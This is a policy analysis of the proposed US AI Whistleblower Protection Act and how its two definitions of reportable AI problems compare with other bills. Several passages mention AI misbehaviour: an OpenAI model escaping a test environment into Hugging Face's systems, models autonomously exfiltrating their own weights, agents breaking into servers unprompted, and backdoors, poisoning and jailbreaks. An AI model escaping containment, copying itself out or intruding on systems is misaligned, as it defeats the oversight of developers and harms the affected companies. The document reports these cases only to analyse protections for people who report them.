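# What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let insiders report: "AI security vulnerability" and "AI violation"

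## What is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and why do its definitions matter?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. It would forbid employers from punishing workers who report two kinds of problems with artificial intelligence (AI), which it calls an "AI security vulnerability" and an "AI violation". It would not protect a worker whose report fits neither definition. The lead sponsors are Senators Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, was introduced in the House of Representatives the same day. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, so no court has applied the two definitions, and any statement about their effect is an interpretation of the text.

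### What existing law leaves out

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means that an employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. An anti-retaliation law removes one of those reasons by letting a worker challenge a dismissal, demotion or threat as a response to the worker's report. The dispute then often depends on why the employer acted. Such a law does not oblige the company to fix the problem the worker reported.

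Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case from January 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under a whistleblower statute, a court or agency decides between two such accounts, but only if the worker's report concerned a subject the statute covers.

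Congress has mostly written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. The CITP Blog post *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as following earlier protections for workers in nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989) and the airlines. Finance got its protections through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 crisis. No federal whistleblower law is specific to AI. An engineer at a listed AI company can therefore rely on a statute if she discovers accounting fraud, but may well have none if she discovers that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

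Her problem is that most private-sector whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal law generally protects private workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. New York is the exception they name. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 also covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" where nobody has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees.

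In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because no law yet forbade many of the risks they feared, and that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

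The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), said that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from making disclosures to the federal government. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley made the same argument in nearly the same words in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but referred to the companies' "alleged use" of such agreements.

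It is harder to establish how much the gap matters in practice. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the test environment for a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body, and they judge it unclear whether current law would protect her. Breaking into another company's computers is generally a federal crime, but no break-in had happened when she gave her warning, so she would have been reporting a risk.

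### Who may report, and to whom

The bill would protect a covered worker who reports on a covered subject to a permitted recipient.

Almost anyone who works for pay could be a "covered individual" under the bill. The term includes current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is any person or business engaged in commerce that pays such an individual for work. The bill does not limit protection to people who work for AI companies, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the protected group that way. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model would count as an employer, and so would a bank that scores loan applications automatically.

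Section 3 of the bill lists the recipients. Outside the company they are:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress.

A worker may report internally to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate, end or otherwise deal with the misconduct. The bill would also protect a worker who starts, testifies in or assists an official investigation based on such information. The bill does not include the word "federal" before "regulatory or law enforcement agency", so a state agency seems to qualify.

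The recipients listed in section 3 do not include the press, the general public, outside researchers or advocacy groups. The people whose letter made the case for such a law published it, which would not count as a report to any listed recipient, though the same warning sent to a Senate committee could qualify. A worker who gave it to a newspaper would have to look for protection elsewhere, and a promise of silence like the one Kokotajlo refused could still hold her back. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so it is open to dispute whether it covers a worker who hands over material that another law forbids her to disclose.

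A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. The worker could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights.

Most claims would depend on what the worker reported, since nearly every worker is covered and everyone can reach a supervisor or a member of Congress. For example, an engineer might be fired for writing to her senator that her employer's new model is worse than advertised. She is a covered individual and the senator is a permitted recipient, but the bill would help her only if she described an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation, or reasonably believed that she did.

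### The two definitions

Section 2 of the bill defines eight terms, starting with the two subjects it covers. An AI security vulnerability is "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", whether "by theft or other means". The definition explicitly covers acquisition by foreign entities.

The bill's definition of "AI violation" has two clauses. The federal-law clause, section 2(2)(A), covers "any violation of Federal law", including rules and regulations, that relates to or occurs during the development, deployment or use of AI. The danger clause, section 2(2)(B), covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Only the danger clause covers conduct that breaks no law and exposes no technology to theft, so how well the bill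 addresses the 2024 letter depends largely on how a court would read that clause.

The other six terms fix the reach of these two.

| Term in section 2 | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (3) | The technology that an AI violation must involve, in five overlapping descriptions |
| Artificial system (4) | The software and tools that count, leaving out common commercial products with AI inside, such as a word processor |
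| Commerce (5) and employer (8) | Who may not retaliate |
| Covered individual (6) | Who has protection |
| Emerging artificial intelligence technology (7) | The systems that a security lapse must expose: those at or above the state of the art at the time |

Only the security definition includes the state-of-the-art requirement. A report about lax protection of an outdated model would therefore probably not qualify as a report of a security vulnerability, while an AI violation can involve a system of any age or quality. The definitions of artificial intelligence and an artificial system are also circular, because four of the five descriptions of artificial intelligence begin with "an artificial system", and the definition of an artificial system refers back to "other forms of artificial intelligence". Both definitions name machine learning, so the circularity should cause little trouble for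 current AI models, but it could matter more for older kinds of automated software.

The danger clause covers disclosure of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, not disclosure of the danger alone. Supporters tend to describe it more broadly. Sayidali and colleagues call it the bill's defining feature because, they say, it protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, and they contrast it with SB 53, a California law that sets its threshold at catastrophic risk. Coons's office kept the requirement of a failure in its summary, which refers to "failures to respond to substantial dangers", but dropped the word "specific".

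### Versions and status

The Senate referred its bill, S. 1792, to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Grassley chairs a different committee, so he cannot schedule a committee vote on the bill himself. His office has publicized a letter from 22 groups urging HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it. In the House, the Education and Workforce Committee has authority over labor law. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, named California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as the leaders of the House version. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists six Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, and no action after the introduction.

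In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also tried to add their proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes nearly every year. The Congressional Record for 24 June 2026 lists their amendment, number 6115, to the Senate's version, S. 4784, with the note "ordered to lie on the table". This means the amendment was available for a later vote, not that the Senate had debated or adopted it. The same day's list contains more than 230 amendments.

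Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as "nearly identical" to the 2025 bill, which leaves open whether the wording of either definition changed. A single word can matter in this kind of statute, so the May 2025 text remains the safer basis for reading the definitions. Sayidali and colleagues also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors and providing meaningful remedies. The 2025 bill already does both, naming independent contractors in section 2(6) and setting out remedies in section 3. If the amendment does widen the protection, it must do so in some other way.

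The defense bill then stalled in the Senate. A motion to end debate on whether to take up S. 4784 failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft. This suggests that the full Senate had still not passed a version, in which case amendment 6115 had not become part of one. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed a final defense bill among the things Congress had to negotiate and pass. Negotiators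 could still add the whistleblower language to it.

Grassley had also tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent in late September 2026, Legal 500 reports. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The article, dated 5 November, doesn't give the result of the attempt, but it describes the bill as still pending, so it had not become law by then.

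A third proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would require the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks and outside audits, and would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that it also has whistleblower provisions, but they consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

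Democrats won both chambers in the election of 3 November 2026 and will take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. Unless S. 1792 or H.R. 3460 becomes law before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills and could redraft both definitions.

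## What counts as an "AI security vulnerability"?

Under the Act, an AI security vulnerability is a weakness that could let somebody obtain an advanced AI system. A worker reporting one would not have to show that anyone had stolen the system, that the weakness had caused harm or that the employer had broken a law. But many problems that security specialists call vulnerabilities do not involve anyone obtaining a system, and the definition leaves out most of those.

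### A weakness is enough

Section 2(1) of the bill starts with "any failure or lapse in security". A lapse suggests that a protection existed and then stopped working, as when a company forgets to close a departed engineer's account. "Failure" is broader and can cover a protection the company never put in place. Neither word requires bad intent or applies only to computer networks, so an unlocked server room could qualify. The definition also doesn't specify whose security must fail. If an engineer found that a cloud provider had left her employer's model exposed, she could report the provider's lapse, and her employer could not lawfully punish her for it.

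The definition does not say what counts as a failure. Suppose a developer protects its best model as well as any competitor does, but a foreign intelligence service could still break in. The employer could argue that it had met every industry expectation and so had not failed. Such cases could be common. In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told the Pentagon and the White House budget office that private industry could not adequately address insider threats alone, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. If he is right, even a company with the best security in the industry can be open to theft. The worker would have the better argument, because the definition depends on what a weakness makes possible and does not mention reasonable precautions.

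The next words, "could potentially allow", set a very low threshold. The bill doesn't require the theft to have happened, or to be likely or imminent, whereas the danger clause covers only a "substantial and specific" danger. An engineer who finds that forty contractors share one password to a model could therefore report it the same day. Taken literally, the words would cover almost any weakness, however hard to exploit. A court that wanted to exclude far-fetched scenarios would probably rely on the word "failure".

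The weakness must allow "a person (including a foreign entity)" to acquire the technology. In federal statutes "person" normally includes companies as well as individuals, so the acquirer could be a competitor, a criminal group or an employee leaving for a new job. The words in brackets mean that foreign intelligence services are almost certainly covered too. Other proposals are narrower. An amendment in the U.S. House (2026), dated 18 June, lists among its risks the theft of AI by a "covered nation" in a manner that significantly threatens national security. The whistleblower bill would cover even theft by an American start-up with no hostile purpose.

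The acquisition can happen "by theft or other means". An accidental upload to a public website would seem to qualify, although an employer might argue that the word "theft" limits the phrase to wrongful methods. The requirement of a security failure is a clearer limit. Deliberately publishing a model for anyone to download, or selling a copy to a foreign customer, is a business decision rather than a security failure. An employee who thinks the decision reckless would have to rely on the bill's other definition, "AI violation".

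### The ordinary meaning of "vulnerability"

Security specialists usually sort threats to a computer system by whether they affect its confidentiality (who can see it), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether it works when people need it). A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone undermine any of the three.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used this approach in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to track AI incidents and test powerful models before release. He defines nearly the same term, "artificial intelligence security vulnerability", as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to subvert the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without authorization. His examples include data poisoning, model theft or extraction, and attacks that bypass safety mechanisms. PolicySoup's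 *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) lists a bill with the same stated purpose, which Congress received on 21 July 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Only one of Warner's concerns, someone else acquiring the system, clearly falls within the whistleblower definition. A break-in that exposed millions of users' conversations would seriously breach confidentiality, but the conversations are not an AI system. An attack that shut a model down would not give the attacker a copy of it.

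In another respect, the whistleblower bill is broader. Warner's definition covers a weakness "in an artificial intelligence system", while the whistleblower bill covers any security failure that exposes such a system. Poor vetting of employees, for example, could let someone steal a model even though it isn't a weakness in the model itself. If Congress enacted both bills, two federal laws would give almost identical terms different meanings, and a worker who relied on the wrong definition could lose her protection.

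### Which systems count

A worker has to read three definitions to find out whether the exposed technology counts. The definition of "AI security vulnerability" covers "emerging artificial intelligence technology", which the bill defines as a kind of "artificial system". An artificial system is a data system, software, application, tool or utility that operates at least partly through machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence", and the bill's definition of artificial intelligence is circular.

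The circularity matters mainly for software without machine learning, such as a planning program that follows hand-written rules. Few such programs would also be state-of-the-art, so the circularity should rarely decide whether a security report qualifies.

The drafters probably created the circular definition by combining two older laws. The bill's five descriptions of artificial intelligence closely follow section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which uses the phrase "artificial system" without defining it. The bill's definition of an artificial system resembles the one for an "artificial *intelligence* system" in the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on how federal agencies use AI. If the drafters shortened that term to "artificial system", they attached the second law's definition to a phrase that had its everyday meaning in the first law. The text of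 S. 1792 also says an artificial system includes AI built into an "agency business process", an odd phrase in a bill about employers in general, which also suggests that the definition came from a law about federal agencies.

Borrowing would also explain the exclusion of common commercial products that have AI built into them. A law that makes agencies list their uses of AI has good reason to leave out ordinary software such as word processors. The exclusion has no such purpose in a whistleblower law, and employers could use it to argue that a popular chatbot, which is certainly a common commercial product, isn't covered. But the exclusion shouldn't apply to a chatbot, because its AI is the product itself and not a feature embedded in something else. When a company puts its best model into office software, the exclusion would cover the office software, but the model should still count as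 a system of its own.

Warner avoided these difficulties by adopting the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The sponsors of the whistleblower bill could do the same.

### The state-of-the-art test

An artificial system is "emerging" only if its "performance, complexity, or autonomy" is comparable to, or exceeds, capabilities "generally considered state-of-the-art". A system can qualify on any one of these measures, so an agent that works unusually well without supervision might count even if its answers are mediocre. A close competitor of the best model can also qualify, since its capabilities need only be "comparable".

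The bill doesn't name an agency, benchmark or list to settle what people generally consider state-of-the-art. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with all AI or with systems of the same kind. A model that designs proteins could be the best at that task and useless at nearly everything else. Since the definition refers to "capabilities" in the plural, the protein model probably counts, but an employer could dispute it. An unfinished model may also fall outside the definition, because a system has to exhibit its abilities and a half-trained one may not yet do so.

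The test applies at "the time of the AI security vulnerability", so a model that led the field last year may not qualify if someone leaves it exposed today. That date is uncertain when a weakness lasts for months. For example, a company might misconfigure a server in January, when its model is the best available, and an engineer might find the error in October, after several competitors have overtaken it. Her report should still qualify, because the vulnerability existed in January. If the error began only in October, her report might fall outside the definition, although she could still argue that she reasonably believed the model was comparable to the leaders.

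This is a poor way to identify dangerous thefts. If criminals could use a model to attack hospitals' computers last year, they can probably still do so, unless defenses have improved. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, uses a different test. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*, the bill covers advanced models whose capabilities could cause severe national security harm if stolen, including models that match or surpass human experts in areas such as cyber operations or biological analysis. Such a model would not lose coverage merely because a better one appeared.

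However, the Young-Kelly test would be harder for an individual worker to apply. An engineer who maintains servers may know that a model is her company's newest without knowing whether it can outperform a biologist. Young and Kelly wrote their test for the National Security Agency, which has experts to consult and would use the test to prepare guidance on protecting AI. A whistleblower law could accept either test and protect reports about a system that is state-of-the-art or would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

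### Stolen weights and stolen methods

The clearest case is a company that keeps the weights of its best model on a poorly protected server. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies them can usually find or write the other files and software needed to run the model, so the lapse could "potentially allow" someone to acquire the working system. That would be true even if, as an employer might argue, a file of numbers does nothing by itself and is therefore not a system that "operates". The U.S. Senate text of Warner's bill gives the employer's argument some support, because it lists configuration files and software libraries as well as weights where it requires developers to give the NSA access to a model before release.

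Concern about such thefts predates the bill. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, described 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain its weights. A later RAND report examines how the government and the developers of the most capable models can strengthen the industry's security. Congress has since addressed part of the problem in Section 6601 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to Legis1, directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries.

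Banks's letter of October 2026 focused on employees, warning that a malicious insider could steal weights or plant hidden access points in software that the military uses. The letter did not identify a new case of espionage at the companies working with the Pentagon, so it is better evidence of official concern than of how often thefts occur. Banks cited one conviction, from January 2026, of a former Google engineer who committed economic espionage by stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit businesses based in China.

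That conviction points to a gap in the definition, which covers the technology but not information about it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes the bill as protecting reports of security vulnerabilities that could let bad actors steal "model weights or algorithmic secrets". Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, such as a cheaper way to train a model. They can be as valuable to a competitor as the weights, since they would help it build the next model as well as copy the current one.

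The text supports Bullock and Arnold's reading only in part. A document that explains a training method is not a data system, software, application, tool or utility. It might count as artificial intelligence, which the bill defines to include "a set of techniques", but the security definition depends on the narrower term "artificial system". Training software is more likely to qualify, because the bill expressly includes software established mainly for researching or developing AI. The software itself would still have to show state-of-the-art performance, complexity or autonomy.

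A worker who reports that outsiders could read her company's research notes might therefore not be protected. Her case for protection would be stronger if the same weakness also exposed a model and she said so in her report. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "model weights, source code and nonpublic training methods" to the definition.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's computers or obtaining the model's weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

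The words "other means" could cover a competitor that imitates a model by querying it on a mass scale. The definition of emerging AI technology also depends on how well a system performs, so a successful imitation might itself qualify. Yet the competitor would have built the imitation, and "acquired" more naturally means obtaining something that already exists. It is also unclear where security failed, since the service is meant to answer questions. The worker's case would be stronger if the company had forbidden automated mass querying but had left its systems unable to detect it.

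More recent proposals address distillation explicitly. The June U.S. House amendment lists "systematic querying" separately from the copying of model weights. PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026) describes an August 2026 Senate bill meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. Other members wrote these texts a year later, so they are weak evidence of what the whistleblower bill's sponsors intended, but they show that some drafters preferred to name extraction rather than rely on a general word like "theft" to cover it.

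### Tampering, jailbreaks and escapes

The security definition doesn't cover a weakness that lets an attacker alter a model but not acquire it, even though secretly altering a model may do more damage than stealing it. An attacker might corrupt the training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. But someone who can change a model's files can often copy them too. A worker who discovers that outsiders could plant a backdoor therefore has reason to check whether they could also download the model, since her protection may depend on it.

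A jailbreak is a prompt that causes a model to ignore its safeguards and, for example, help plan a cyberattack. It is further from the definition because the user obtains a harmful answer but not the model. The danger clause may protect an employee who reports that her company has ignored a serious jailbreak, but only if she meets that clause's additional conditions.

The hardest case is a model that copies itself to an outside computer without any human thief. "Person" would not ordinarily include software, so the model cannot be the one that acquires the technology. But the definition requires only that the lapse could allow a person to acquire it. Once the weights are on a rented server, the server's owner or anyone who breaks into it might take them, and that should be enough. A model that copied itself to another machine inside the company would be less likely to qualify if nobody unauthorized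 could reach that machine. The summer 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems would raise the same question of whether the failure that let the model out could have let someone obtain it.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, avoids this reasoning by naming the event to be reported. Companies that supply the most capable AI models to the Pentagon would have to report any instance in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its weights, even if no person received a copy. The bill also names poisoned training data, backdoors and models that evade their safeguards, so it covers tampering and some of the behavior behind jailbreaks.

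### The incidents listed in S. 5601

On 29 September 2026, Gillibrand and Banks introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which develops the reporting idea further. The Vanguard USA (2026) summarizes the bill's reportable events as known or suspected material incidents affecting the security of a company's models, "such as espionage, unauthorized access, theft, exfiltration, sabotage or manipulation". Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without permission.

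The table compares these events with the whistleblower bill's security definition, assuming that the model involved is state-of-the-art.

| Incident in S. 5601 | Would a report of the underlying weakness fit the whistleblower definition? |
|---|---|
| Theft or exfiltration of a model | Yes, if a person could obtain the model |
| Espionage | Yes if the spy could obtain the model; doubtful if only research methods were exposed |
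| Unauthorized access | Only if the intruder could copy the model, not merely use it |
| Sabotage or manipulation | No, unless the same weakness would also let the intruder copy the model |

S. 5601 includes more kinds of harm than the whistleblower bill, but it covers only "material" incidents, a limit the whistleblower definition lacks, and its duty applies only to large military suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, a company would need Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It would also need either to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or to use a model from a company that had. The whistleblower bill would protect an engineer at a small start-up that had never sold anything to the government.

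The two bills also rely on different parties to report problems. S. 5601 would require the company to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that presents an acute national security risk, and to recertify its security information at least every 90 days. The whistleblower bill would protect employees who report problems, without changing the company's duties. Each bill could make up for a weakness in the other. An employee who learned that her company had hidden an act of sabotage could not rely on the definition of "AI security vulnerability", since nobody had acquired the model. But if S. 5601 were law and required the company to report the sabotage, its silence could violate federal law, and the whistleblower bill separately covers such violations.

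## Which breaches of law count as an "AI violation"?

The federal-law clause requires only some connection between a breach of federal law and AI, so it can cover disputes that have almost nothing to do with the technology. But it would protect few warnings about frontier models, the most capable of their time, because Congress has passed hardly any law on how companies must build or test them.

### How loose the connection can be

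Under S. 1792, an AI violation must be "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. A bank that uses a scoring model to reject loan applicants because of their race violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through its use of AI, so a loan officer who reported it would qualify for protection. An accountant at an AI company who reported that executives had invented chatbot revenue to attract investors would also qualify.

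"Committed during" may require only that the violation and the AI work happen at the same time. Suppose an AI start-up illegally withholds overtime pay from its receptionist while its engineers train a model. The unpaid wages have nothing to do with the model, but the company withheld them during the development of AI. The employer would argue that Congress can't have meant unpaid overtime to be an "AI violation". The receptionist could reply that courts try not to treat any phrase in a statute as redundant, and that "committed during" would add very little if the violation also had to relate to AI.

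Each side can cite a Supreme Court decision. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Court read "in relation to" narrowly in an identity-theft law. But that law was a criminal statute, and the Court has read whistleblower law more broadly. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection to people who work for a listed company's contractors. The dissenting justices warned that a babysitter might sue a parent who worked for a listed company, but the majority didn't think this concern justified a narrower reading.

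As with security lapses, workers could report breaches by others as well as by their employer. An engineer at a cloud company could report a customer's violation, and a nurse could report the maker of an unlawful diagnostic tool that her hospital bought.

However, the bill protects people only from retaliation by an employer that pays them. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves a gap for researchers at independent testing organizations. Such a researcher may be well placed to notice that a developer has misrepresented test results to a regulator. If she reported it, the bill would stop her employer from firing her, but it would not stop the developer, which doesn't pay her, from cutting off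 her access to its models.

### Is the breadth justified?

The best argument for a broad clause is that companies in every industry now use AI. A list of the federal laws that count would soon be out of date, and a worker would have to check it before speaking up. Senator Grassley has also seen how narrow wording can leave whistleblowers unprotected. Gitau and colleagues write that in 2010 he and Senator Patrick Leahy objected to the Labor Department's handling of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. Narrow readings had contributed to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries.

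However, other laws already protect workers who report much of what the clause covers. The Fair Labor Standards Act forbids retaliation against workers who complain about unpaid overtime, and other statutes protect many employees who report financial fraud. The AI bill would add a second claim with a larger award. A worker who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley recovers her lost pay with interest, while the AI bill would double the lost pay. Two accountants who reported identical frauds could receive different sums because only one of their employers trained AI models. The clause also sets no minimum level of seriousness, so filing a form late could count as an AI violation.

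These objections apply mostly to "committed during". If Congress deleted those words, the loan officer and the accountant would still qualify, and the wage law would still protect the receptionist. Keeping "related to" seems well worth some duplication, because a worker who discovers an unlawful use of AI can't be expected to know which older statute, if any, protects her.

### The federal laws that could apply

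Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A developer would violate it by advertising a children's chatbot as independently tested when no outsider had examined it. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

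The ban on unfair practices can apply even without a false claim. The FTC has used it against companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham. But a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. That is hard to show when a model has not been released outside the company that built it.

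Some of the most alarming incidents may violate computer-crime law. An employee who told an AI agent to break into a competitor's server would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. When agents break in without anyone's instruction, it is doubtful that anyone has committed a crime, because the main offenses depend on what a person knew or intended. The case would be stronger if managers discovered the break-in and let the agents continue. A worker who reported the break-in would need only a reasonable belief that it broke the law.

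Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and other sensitive technology abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, to its Entity List on 23 November. Megaspeed had faced allegations of helping provide restricted chips to China. A supplier that sent Megaspeed advanced AI chips without the necessary license would break federal export rules. A shipping clerk who reported the sale could argue that the violation related to AI development, since companies train models on such chips.

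The federal false-statements law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to the government about something material to its work. Suppose a developer lets the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) review a model and tells CAISI that the model refused every request for help with a biological weapon. If internal tests showed otherwise, the statement could be a crime even though the company had volunteered for the review. Failing to mention the tests would usually not be a crime unless another rule required the company to disclose them.

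The bill would protect the engineer who prepared the false report if she disclosed that it was false, but it doesn't expressly protect a worker who simply refuses to write such a report. Gitau and colleagues propose adding that protection, which federal employees already have.

Securities law forbids material lies to investors, including investors in private companies. A developer would violate it by telling buyers of its shares that outside experts had cleared a new model when those experts had urged a delay. The AI bill would matter most for internal reports at privately held developers. Sarbanes-Oxley generally covers listed companies and their contractors, while the Dodd-Frank Act protects only whistleblowers who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An engineer at a private company who told only her supervisor could fall outside both.

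None of these laws requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to tell the government whenever it loses control of one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes several attempts to change this, including a bill that would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down. In mid-September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

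### Broken safety promises

Many developers have published their own safety policies. If a company promises in its policy to test every model for its ability to assist cyberattacks and then skips the test, no general federal law makes that a violation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a president's signature turns a text into law only if Congress has passed it. An employee who reported that her company had never appointed the auditor would therefore not be reporting a violation of federal law.

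A false statement about an auditor could be an "AI violation". If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, the claim could be deceptive under the FTC Act. Telling a federal official the same thing could violate the false-statements law.

A promise that was sincere when the company made it is harder to classify. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, for example in its 2011 complaint against Facebook, and could treat a specific commitment to test models the same way. But deception law protects customers from being misled about what they buy. Someone choosing a tool to summarize documents may not care whether its maker tested its ability to help with biological weapons, even though a failure to test could endanger many other people. A worker who discovers a skipped test should therefore find out what the company has told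 customers, investors and the government about that test, and report that as well.

### Why a breach of state law does not count

The clause covers only "Federal law", but most of the binding American rules on frontier safety are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. California's attorney general is probably a permitted recipient of reports under the federal bill, but if an engineer reported a breach of SB 53 to that office, the federal-law clause would help her only if she reasonably believed that the same conduct broke federal law. Otherwise, she would have to rely on SB 53's own whistleblower provisions or on the federal bill's danger clause.

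New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill more recently, shortly before June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed Illinois's SB 315 among existing state "statutes".

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed extending the clause to any state law insofar as it relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, and expressly adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients of reports. They argue that the federal statute would otherwise protect less than some state laws already do. As precedent, they cite the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing federal from state law.

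That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Whistleblower Protection Act governs how the federal government treats its own employees, whereas the AIWI and CARMA proposal would let state legislatures expand a right to sue private companies in federal court. Each new state AI law would make the federal statute cover more reports without a vote in Congress. Two engineers doing the same job for the same company could have different federal protection because they worked in different states. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge "doctrinal complications".

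Differences among state laws add to the difficulty. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned at a December 2026 panel that states could define AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The laws also change quickly. Gitau and colleagues cite Colorado's SB 205, but Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement on 14 May (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

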